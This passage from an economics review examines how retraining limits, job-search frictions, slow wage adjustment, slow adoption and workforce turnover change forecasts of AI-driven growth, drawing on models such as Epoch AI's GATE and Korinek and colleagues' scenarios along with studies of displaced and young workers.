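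Better training also wouldn't be enough if displaced workers ran out of money first. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a government that could fully relieve displaced workers' need to borrow would have no efficiency reason to slow automation. In Levy Yeyati's model, income support for people in the queue would lead more of them to keep waiting, as longer unemployment benefits did. That would prevent some exits, but the queue would get longer because there would be no more places.

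### What delay would cost

None of these models explains how productive AI will be. Levy Yeyati takes the gain from outside estimates and assumes it is the same at either speed of adoption. But the gain is closely connected to the amount of automation, and those estimates don't describe an economy that automates 35 percent of its labour tasks. With labour at 60 percent of costs, as in his calibration, and displaced workers equally productive elsewhere, AI would have to do the newly automated tasks roughly 38 percent more cheaply than people to deliver the 7.2 percent gain. AI that needs constant supervision might not save that much, while the cheap AI workers in the rapid-transformation models would save far more.

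The speed of adoption could also change the size of the gain from AI. If AI improves mainly through use, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, slower adoption would slow that improvement. Lehr and Restrepo leave out learning through use and acknowledge that it could justify a subsidy for new technology, which would offset some or all of their tax. But a firm that automates in a hurry may do it badly and have to reorganise again.

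The models do account for the income lost through delay. If AI eventually raised output by 20 percent, getting that gain six years later would cost about 1.2 years of the economy's current output, before discounting. If AI raised output tenfold, the same delay would cost far more, and the economy could then easily support people who never worked again. But the calculation doesn't require that they receive that support. In Levy Yeyati's accounts, a fast transition can pass the test even if every displaced worker ends up poorer.

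The models leave out both the lives that AI could save and any harm that losing a job does to a worker's health. A medical AI that finds tumours earlier would save people every year that hospitals used it, so a six-year delay could do more harm through deaths than the queue does through lost earnings. A break-even productivity gain can't settle how to weigh lives saved against harm to workers, but governments may be able to slow AI that replaces workers without slowing AI that saves lives. For example, a tax on replacing workers could exempt a hospital that keeps its radiologists and gives them software to catch the tumours they miss.

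## What happens to growth forecasts when frictions are added to the models

A growth forecast that includes frictions is hard to judge without a frictionless forecast from the same model. Few models allow this comparison, because those built to forecast growth from AI usually assume that workers move freely, and those built to study retraining usually take the gain from AI as given. Two exceptions are Epoch AI's GATE, which simulates the world economy from 2025, and a model of the American economy by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

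### A model that uses AI as soon as it pays

In GATE, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. This lets AI do more tasks, with more copies working on each one, and the extra output funds further investment. An imaginary "social planner" decides how much to invest and which tasks AI should do, with the aim of making households as well off as possible over time.

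By default, *GATE* calculates output as

Y = A·T^0.65·K^0.35

where K is capital and T combines all the tasks that labour performs. People and AI workers add together on any task that AI can do, and only people count on the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people hold back output, though a little less than in the surveying firm.

Even the default version includes one friction, the added cost of expanding quickly. If the planner spends as much on ordinary capital in one year as the existing stock is worth, only about 73 percent of that spending becomes usable capital. This added cost rises even more steeply for chips, according to Epoch AI's guide to the model.

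Potlogea and Ho report that, with these settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth becomes explosive, meaning more than 30 percent a year, when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The simulated world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

The same simulation has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Actual investment was far lower. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason, but one possible reason they give is that investors expect regulation to hold back adoption. If so, actual investment already reflects a friction that GATE leaves out. Epoch AI stresses that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and it trusts the general patterns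 more than the numbers.

### Workers who can never change jobs

Potlogea and Ho turned on three optional additions to the model to see whether more realistic assumptions would make these results less extreme. The first accounts for AI developers capturing only part of the value of their research. At the chosen setting, the model treats each dollar of research spending as if it were ten cents. In the second, investors face a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Together these two reduce initial investment in AI from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The third stops workers from ever moving out of an automated task.

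With all three additions switched on in GATE, the world economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The additions seem to remove about half of the growth that GATE otherwise produces at this stage, but 12 percent is far above the 2 or 3 percent that rich countries are used to. It matches the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia and would double output in about six years. Even with the additions, growth becomes explosive at around full automation.

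Investors' doubts affect that 12 percent less than they might seem to. Planners in GATE learn that the pessimistic case was wrong once AI has automated more than 30 percent of tasks. At 40 percent, they are no longer cautious, though the economy has fewer chips because of their past caution.

According to *GATE*, the ban on changing jobs by itself typically has modest effects on the path of growth. Suppose, in the paper's production formula, that AI can do 40 percent of tasks, AI labour is unlimited and capital stays the same. Output then rises to 2.3 times its original level if displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, and to 1.7 times if they can't move. The difference is smaller with less AI labour. If AI only doubled the labour on each automated task, output would rise 24 percent with job changes and 17 percent without them.

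In GATE, immobile workers make the economy poorer during the transition, but the difference disappears once AI can do everything.

*GATE* says in one place that displaced workers stay in their old task and in another that they leave the labour force for good. The difference matters a great deal to the workers, but it has little effect on output when AI labour is plentiful.

Epoch AI calls both the ban on workers' movement and the default of free movement unrealistic extremes, which it included to test how much the friction matters. The test is convincing for retraining. If growth is rapid even when workers never retrain, it would also be rapid if retraining took three years, at least under GATE's other assumptions.

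But the test leaves out slow adoption. Once AI can do a task, the planner assigns computing power to it as soon as that is worthwhile, without waiting for hospitals to rewrite their procedures or regulators to approve the change. The ban on changing jobs tightens the bottleneck at the remaining tasks but doesn't delay the use of AI. The 12 percent figure is therefore good evidence against the view that immobile workers alone will keep growth ordinary, but weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly.

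If an adoption lag made every task take five more years to reach the market, growth would accelerate about five years later but might accelerate just as much. A lag would keep growth low only if organisations adopted AI at very different times, which would spread out the gains, or if the delay reduced the revenue that pays for new chips.

### Objections from both sides

*On Not Feeling the AGI*, a forum post, mainly criticises GATE for leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions. It argues that without them the model can't show what to expect if AI does not take off, which it considers the most interesting question. Potlogea and Ho report similar complaints about diffusion. Sceptics also told them that automating manual work requires robots, which GATE doesn't model, and that companies with market power might limit the supply of AI workers.

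Other critics find GATE too cautious. It rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and it holds total factor productivity constant, so AI in the model can't speed up the rest of science. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours reviewing the model, thought it handled the way AI revenue pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did.

Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who admired the model but questioned its fixed elasticity of substitution. An AI system might begin by doing routine work for an experienced lawyer, which makes the lawyer more valuable, and later become good enough to supervise or replace the lawyer. A single elasticity can't describe both stages. Golub thought this could change the model's predictions substantially, though the direction isn't obvious, since people might be more useful alongside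 AI than GATE assumes in the early years and less useful later.

Golub also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. These tasks would give displaced workers other work, but they could also become bottlenecks. Golub disliked the idea that an economy can "accumulate" AI labour. In Golub's view, firms accumulate software and specialised equipment, and switch AI workers on and off as needed. This view changes none of GATE's results, but it places the limit on growth in chips and algorithms, where engineers would look for it.

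### A labour market with vacancies and layoffs

Korinek and colleagues model the search for a new job, which GATE leaves out. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published their paper. They estimate AI's current reach partly from how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

Korinek and colleagues divide occupations into two groups in their model. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ about 62 percent of American workers. The second group contains all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. AI directly affects only the first group, because Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid advance in robotics before 2030.

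When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Firms would keep all of these workers if pay fell far enough, but pay falls by only half of the remaining gap each year, so firms lay off the people they don't want at the current wage. Meanwhile, employers in other occupations need more staff. Each month they advertise enough jobs to replace people who have quit and to hire a fraction of the additional workers they want.

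Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but they have more trouble outside their own. The effective number of people looking for work in the other occupations is

S = μ·U₁ + U₂

where U₁ is the number of unemployed people from cognitive occupations and U₂ the number from the other occupations. Korinek and colleagues estimate μ at 0.17 in normal times. They base this on records for 2010 to 2019, when 19 percent of job-finders from cognitive occupations moved to the other group and 11 percent went the other way. At that value, 1,000 unemployed office workers are as likely to fill vacancies for electricians or carers as 170 people who already come from such occupations. In the extreme scenario μ is 0.04, so they count as only 40.

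The lower values are assumptions, but Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for them. Unemployed managers and professionals take jobs outside cognitive work only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. Changing occupation is also probably harder when much of the workforce tries it at once, as in Levy Yeyati's queues.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
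| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Productivity gain on that work, in logarithms (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker, percent | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's group (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
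| Share of additional jobs advertised each month, percent | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, percent compared with no AI | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Pay in other occupations, percent compared with no AI | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
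| Unemployment among all workers, percent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

A log gain of 0.80 means that AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does. In the extreme scenario, displaced workers find it harder to switch occupations, but employers in the growing occupations advertise new jobs much faster, so not all the frictions get worse from left to right.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030 (0.5 × 0.6), and the economy grows 15.4 percent a year even though nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. In GATE's default scenario, growth passes 20 percent at a similar share of tasks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since GATE counts tasks that AI can do and covers the whole world, but both models produce growth far above anything in American experience even with severe labour frictions.

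### What the job frictions cost

In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP would be higher if workers could move freely between the two groups and earned the same wage in both. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 would be about 44 percent above the path without AI, instead of 32.4 percent. In the substantial scenario, it would be about 9 percent above, instead of 8.3 percent. The labour frictions therefore reduce the gain by roughly a quarter in the extreme scenario and by less than a tenth in the substantial one. This is consistent with Adão and colleagues' model, where the loss from slow adjustment grows faster than the innovation.

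Unemployment accounts for only part of this loss. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with pay that adjusts immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers fell to 2.6 percent, but their pay ended up 42 percent below its path without AI. GDP was 36.6 percent above its path without AI, still well below the 44 percent gain, because too many people were competing for the remaining cognitive work while other employers were short of staff.

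When pay is very rigid and closes only a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn 2.8 percent more than they would without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP is 29.2 percent above the path without AI. The speed at which pay adjusts mostly determines whether cognitive workers lose income through lower wages or lost jobs. It changes GDP by about 7 percentage points at most.

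How easily the economy can add capital has a larger effect than how quickly wages adjust. By default, the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use. If it grew only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21.3 percent above the path without AI, compared with 43.3 percent if investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return. The average wage varies even more, from 9 percent below the path without AI to 30 percent above it. Financing and building data centres quickly could therefore raise both output and average pay more than faster wage adjustment would.

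In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

But compensation could be much harder to afford. Another scenario combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's rate of replacement and poor job search, and makes capital scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Levy Yeyati's case against fast adoption is also strongest for this kind of AI.

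### People the model leaves out

The model does not include generational turnover. New entrants join the two groups of occupations, and the unemployed, in proportion to each group's current size, so a student who sees office jobs disappearing is no more likely to train as an electrician. In Adão and colleagues' model, by contrast, new entrants' choices of occupation drive most of the long-run adjustment.

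Turnover could matter even by 2030. Suppose 2.5 percent of workers retire each year and all the young people who replace them avoid cognitive occupations. Cognitive employment would shrink by about 8.5 percent in three and a half years without any layoffs. That is more than twice the 3.9 percent fall in the substantial scenario and about two-fifths of the 21.5 percent fall in the extreme one. No generation would avoid cognitive work completely, but the calculation suggests that the model may overstate unemployment in the milder scenarios. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much of the historical movement between occupations has come from people entering and leaving the labour force.

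Other omissions could make the results too optimistic. The labour force grows at the same rate in every scenario, so nobody gives up and leaves it for good, as a quarter of displaced workers do on Levy Yeyati's faster path. People who find work in the other group earn its full wage immediately, although studies of laid-off workers find lasting losses of pay. And nobody loses a job because unemployed people are spending less, an omission that could be serious with 12 percent of the workforce unemployed.

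The model probably understates AI's effect on research. In the model, AI increases the research budget only by making the economy richer, and in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback through which AI research could accelerate. Any direct improvement in AI is an assumption built into the model.

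### Adoption as an assumption

The frictions in the model slow down workers, not the spread of AI. To a first approximation, the gain in TFP is

TFP gain ≈ 0.6·m·d·a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. The diffusion share d starts at 0.10 in mid-2026 in every scenario, and Korinek and colleagues choose its value for 2030. Firms in the model don't decide how quickly to adopt AI, and no shortage of trained staff holds them back.

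Suppose the extreme scenario came true except that adoption was lower, with AI doing 20 percent of the work it could help with instead of 60 percent. The product m·d·a would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, and the TFP gain would fall from about 13 percent to about 4 percent. If workers could change jobs freely in both cases, the GDP gain would fall from about 44 percent to about 12 percent.

Slow adoption on this scale would remove almost three quarters of the gain, while the frictions in job search and pay would remove about a quarter. Growth forecasts therefore differ mostly because forecasters choose different values for m, d and a, and very little because they disagree about how quickly laid-off workers find jobs.

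Because m and d enter the model only as a product, its growth forecast also can't show whether institutions are slow or AI is limited. Suppose AI could help with half of all work, but hospitals, banks and courts used it for only 20 percent of that. The model would forecast the same growth if AI could help with a sixth of all work and employers used it for 60 percent of that.

Falling pay doesn't slow adoption in the extreme scenario either. AI does an automated task for about 55 percent less than a person did at the old wage, so pay would have to fall by more than that before a firm would save money by giving the work back to people. In the test with flexible wages, pay falls by only 42 percent.

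### What Americans expect

Because the results depend so heavily on these inputs, Korinek and colleagues asked the public to estimate them. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults on when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people would use AI at work, how much time AI saves, whether it would work alone, and how long someone who lost a job to AI would need to find work in another occupation.

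The median respondent expects AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, which translates into an m of 0.44, close to the extreme scenario. Expectations about use are lower, with a d of 0.40. Respondents expect displaced workers to need about eight months to find a new occupation. About 30 percent of respondents think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it at least halves the time.

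Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result is GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, growth of 5.3 percent a year and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the growth results runs from about 3 to 10 percent. Respondents were not asked to predict GDP, so these results were calculated by running their answers through the model.

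One survey answer suggests that the estimate of m is too high. Cognitive workers gave a median of 27 percent when asked what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do as well as they could by 2030, whereas the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower figure for all cognitive work would reduce m to about 0.17, below its value in even the modest scenario. The lower figure may be more accurate, since people may know their own jobs better than they know AI, or it may be too low because they underestimate how replaceable they are.

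### When expertise sets the pace

Hobler (November 2025) derives the speed at which a technology spreads instead of assuming it. That speed depends on how scarce the expertise to use the technology is and on how readily workers move between jobs. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, workers who can't change jobs become unemployed or accept lower pay, but AI spreads just as fast. In Hobler's model, their immobility also slows the spread of AI, for example when a hospital can't adopt it until it hires someone who has already introduced it elsewhere.

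In the extreme scenario, d follows the logistic curve from the first section with a speed κ of about 0.74, rising from 0.10 to 0.60 in three and a half years. If a shortage of experienced people halved that speed, d would reach only 0.29 by 2030. A rough calculation suggests that GDP would then gain about 18 percent instead of 44, assuming workers could otherwise change jobs freely. This loss is much larger than the one from unemployment and slow wages.

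Labour frictions could therefore still hold back growth substantially, but mainly by slowing adoption. Growth would depend less on whether millions of displaced office workers can become electricians than on whether the far smaller number of people who know how to reorganise a firm around AI can move to the employers that need them. The drag on growth would be smaller if AI systems could supply that expertise.

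The models differ most in what their frictions slow down. Jones and Tonetti's model is last in the table for contrast, because it produces slow growth without adjustment frictions.

| Model | Frictions included | What they slow | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Average delay of 3.3 years before investment becomes usable | Growth of capital and AI labour | Growth of 18.5 percent a year instead of 30 |
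| *GATE*, default | Higher costs when chips and capital expand quickly | Investment | Growth can pass 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated |
| *GATE*, with all three additions | Also weak research incentives, investor doubt and no job changes | Investment and the movement of workers | Growth of 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | Difficult job search and slow-moving pay | Re-employment | GDP 8.3 percent higher in 2030, instead of about 9 with free movement |
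| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | The same, with a harder move between occupations | Re-employment | GDP 32 percent higher in 2030, instead of about 44 with free movement |
| Adão and colleagues | Established workers can't change their skills | Movement into new kinds of work | Gains spread over decades when skills are highly specific |
| Levy Yeyati | Limited capacity to retrain and place workers | Re-employment, with permanent exits | Faster adoption raises output only if AI's total gain exceeds about 12 percent |
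| Hobler | Scarce expertise and limited worker mobility | Adoption itself | Gains arrive later |
| Jones and Tonetti | None; tasks not yet automated limit output | Nothing | Growth accelerates slowly |

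## Whether today's workers retrain, retire or are replaced by new entrants

Korinek and colleagues had to guess how hard it would be for displaced office workers to become electricians or carers, and most models of the AI transition include a similar guess. Evidence from earlier job losses can narrow the range of plausible guesses. An occupation adjusts as people in it learn other work, as older workers retire, and as employers hire more or fewer beginners. With AI, the clearest change so far is that employers have hired fewer beginners.

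### What training does for exposed workers

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied training that the American government funds under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) and its predecessor. They could use only 108,215 of more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, mainly because most records lacked occupation codes. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had left the programme in the same year after receiving only help with job search. Both came from the same broad group of occupations and had similar exposure to AI (a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do).

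In the nine months after training, trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI, such as customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 percent) more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. This gain was about 25 percent lower than for trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained only $1,039 per quarter, so training seems to have helped more when it prepared workers to leave AI-exposed work.

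These gains came mostly from the last few years of the data, when employers were short of staff. In a revised version with records up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the return for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. The staff shortage may have made those moves easier, since an employer who can't find experienced staff may take on a retrained clerk. If so, the recent figures are a poor guide to a period in which AI displaces many people at once and they compete for the same vacancies.

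### Who gets trained

People who enter training may differ from those who don't, and matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. A caseworker has to approve each trainee, which Hyman and colleagues think makes selection partly a matter of chance. The two groups also had similar earnings before the training. However, caseworkers may favour applicants who seem likely to succeed, and part of the 14 percent would then be due to who was selected.

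Experiments that assign training at random avoid this problem, and their results are less encouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that older American experiments found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. Recent ten-year evaluations suggest that WIOA's training did not improve outcomes either.

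Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Among participants with detailed enough records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. They scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, based equally on the change in pay and whether the new job was less routine. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change, and the improvements came mostly from pay.

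Even this probably overstates the programme's benefits. The score covers only people with earnings after the programme, so it leaves out those who stayed unemployed. Low earners' pay also tends to recover from a bad year with or without help. Older participants did worse than younger ones, and Jacobs and Canedy think their true disadvantage may be larger. The measure of routine work captures exposure to earlier computers rather than to AI, so someone who left a warehouse for an office might count as a success and be more exposed to AI than before.

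The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hyman and colleagues estimate what training did for its recipients, while Jacobs and Canedy mostly describe people who received none. For growth, the number of training places matters as much as the quality of the courses. WIOA's two main funding streams for adults pay for about 200,000 people to train each year. On the slower of Levy Yeyati's two adoption paths, AI would displace about 4.5 million Americans in the peak year, over twenty times as many.

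Apprenticeships had the best results, though this may partly reflect which workers get them. They made up only 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Expanding them would require employers willing to take on learners, so a government couldn't do it just by paying for more classrooms.

### What it costs to change occupation

Most displaced workers find new jobs without a training programme, often at lower pay. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed Pennsylvanians who had worked for the same firm for at least six years before it shrank by 30 percent or more, and compared them with workers who kept their jobs throughout.

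In the late 1970s, workers who would lose their jobs at the end of 1981 earned $2,804 a year less than those who stayed employed. By 1986 the gap was $8,008, so losing their jobs had cost them about $5,200 a year. Across all workers displaced between 1980 and 1986, the loss five years after displacement was still about 25 percent of their earlier earnings.

Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of displaced workers who never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, because some of them had probably moved to another state or become self-employed. Including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. The true loss is probably between the two estimates, since others in that group must have been unemployed or out of the labour force.

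Pennsylvania's records gave workers' industries but not their occupations. Huckfeldt (2021), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, used a national survey to separate the two. It covered 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and found another. Outside recessions, those who returned to the same broad occupation earned about 5 percent less than before, while those who changed occupation earned about 11 percent less. When occupations were defined more narrowly, people who changed occupation lost up to 2.9 times as much as those who stayed. In a separate survey, the earnings of people who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years, while those who changed still earned markedly less after ten.

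These figures don't prove that changing occupation caused the loss because, as Sarah Bana points out in a study of shrinking occupations, workers choose whether to switch. A bookkeeper with several bookkeeping offers can stay in the field, while one with none may have to take a job in a shop, so the people who switch may have had worse prospects anyway.

Some workers who lose their jobs can't return to their old occupation because new jobs in it require skills they lack, according to Braxton and Taska's *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023). Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2017 to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills rose in each occupation. People who lost jobs in the occupations where demand rose fastest suffered the largest falls in pay. As they explain in the Stone Centre's *Technological change and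 the consequences of job loss*, these larger falls came from people who left the most exposed occupations. Those workers moved to occupations where their existing skills were still useful but the pay was lower. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

Technology can hurt experienced workers even when it helps their occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with job descriptions, then followed individual workers in American administrative records. In an earlier version of the study, technologies that replaced labour reduced earnings for workers of all kinds. Technologies that made labour more productive raised employment in the occupation, but older or highly paid workers tended to lose earnings. This fits Adão and colleagues' account of skill specificity,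 in which an occupation can grow without benefiting its established workers.

The losses appear much smaller when an occupation shrinks gradually. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* finds that Swedish workers in declining occupations lost about 2 to 5 percent of their cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, compared with similar workers in other occupations. Over 28 years, that is about half a year to a year and a half of pay. The displaced Pennsylvanians lost more than a year's pay in the first five years alone. The two groups differ in country and type of worker, as well as in the kind of shock they faced. When an occupation declines over decades, many people can finish their careers in it, and employers can often shrink it by not replacing those who leave.

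Even large losses for displaced workers may reduce total output only modestly. If AI displaces a tenth of all workers, they produce 25 percent less in their new jobs, and labour earns 60 percent of income, output would fall by about 1.5 percent (0.1 × 0.25 × 0.6). That would offset much of a 4 percent gain from AI but little of a 30 percent gain. This estimate may be too high, because part of the pay these workers lose was a union premium or a reward for long service and did not reflect what they produced.

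### Whether technology brings retirement forward

Learning a new skill late in a career may not pay for itself. If a course costs half a year's salary and raises later pay by 10 percent, a 40-year-old recovers the cost in five years, while a 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65 never does. But someone who has kept learning throughout a career may have reason to retire later.

In *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (1993), Bartel and Sicherman found that older American men tended to retire later in industries with steadily fast technological change, because those industries trained their workers more. When change unexpectedly sped up, older men retired sooner. For most office workers, AI looks more like an unexpected speed-up, which would make early retirement more likely.

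*Technical Progress and Early Retirement*, by Ahituv and Zeira (2011), describes two other effects on retirement. Technical progress across the economy raises wages, which encourages older people to keep working. But progress in a worker's own industry makes old skills less valuable, which encourages that worker to retire. Ahituv and Zeira found that Americans were more likely to retire early if their own industry was advancing faster. An AI boom could therefore lead older plumbers to work longer and older translators to retire sooner.

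Some workers retire early after losing a job, so their retirement isn't a free choice. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* examines why technology displaced many older Americans in the 1990s. They were paid partly for skills that were useful only to their employer, and when new technology made those skills less valuable, they were no longer worth their wages to the firm. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) lists earlier retirement among the known consequences of displacement, and shows that men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s had higher death rates afterwards.

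AI has not yet caused a visible wave of retirement. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 50 and over grew about as much in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth. The difference was less than 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 6 points. People join this age group every year as they turn 50, which could hide some early departures. But the rate at which workers left their employers fell at all ages after 2022, and a wave of retirement would have raised it among older workers.

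*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites OECD figures that also suggest older workers in general were not leaving work in unusual numbers. People aged 55 to 64 supplied two-thirds of employment growth between early 2024 and early 2026, while employment rates among young people fell. The figures don't isolate AI-exposed jobs.

### Young people who avoid a threatened trade

An occupation's workforce can also age because young people expect the occupation to disappear and don't enter it. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) study this in *Obsolescence Rents*, named for the extra pay that persuades someone to enter an occupation that may soon become obsolete.

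Suppose everyone knows that driverless lorries will replace drivers in ten years, and that displaced drivers will then earn 25 percent less for the rest of their careers. A 25-year-old who becomes a driver now and works for forty years would lose 7.5 years' pay over the last thirty (30 × 0.25). Ignoring interest, driving would have to pay 75 percent more than the usual wage for the first ten years to be worthwhile. A 55-year-old driver who will retire in ten years needs no extra pay. Older drivers therefore stay, few young people join, and wages rise as the workforce shrinks.

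Cavounidis and colleagues found this pattern among American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, as motor trucks approached widespread use. The number of teamsters fell, while their average age and wages rose. Few would have needed retraining when trucks took over, since many were already close to leaving work. The same behaviour could slow growth if the technology arrives late, because hauliers would run short of drivers before machines could replace them.

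An ageing workforce in AI-exposed jobs might mean that young people are staying away, or that employers don't want them. Pay helps distinguish the two, because employers would have to offer young people more if they were avoiding the work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no obvious relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Young software developers' pay did rise faster than older developers' for a time, though the gap has since narrowed. On the whole, this suggests weaker demand from employers, but the data cover only base salaries, which adjust slowly.

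### Beginners whom nobody hires

Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

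The gap is largest for the youngest workers. The table shows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of how much more slowly employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, based on data from firms with records since 2018. The right-hand column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree.

| Age | Difference, percentage points | Difference allowing for education, percentage points |
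|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 41–49 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the 17.9-point gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent, so AI has not caused widespread job losses in these firms.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their employer, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The fall in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent weaker in occupations one standard deviation higher on this kind of use, and the effect faded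 with age. Where people use AI to assist their work, there is no similar fall in the data, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. An explanation based only on interest rates or the end of a technology boom wouldn't predict this pattern.

The pandemic complicates the ADP figures. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the first 13 points of that fall as a return to normal that was complete by late 2022, and the other 17 as something new.

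Allowing for education matters more, because it halves the estimate. The larger figure is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, since education is then part of how AI affects young workers. But if disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is better. In a second sample of firms, allowing for education reduced the gap from 19 points to 6 and made it statistically insignificant.

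National data show a weaker pattern too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some young people may have found exposed jobs at start-ups outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the patterns they found.

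The best-known null result comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records. They found that using AI chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that any effects were smaller than 1 percent.

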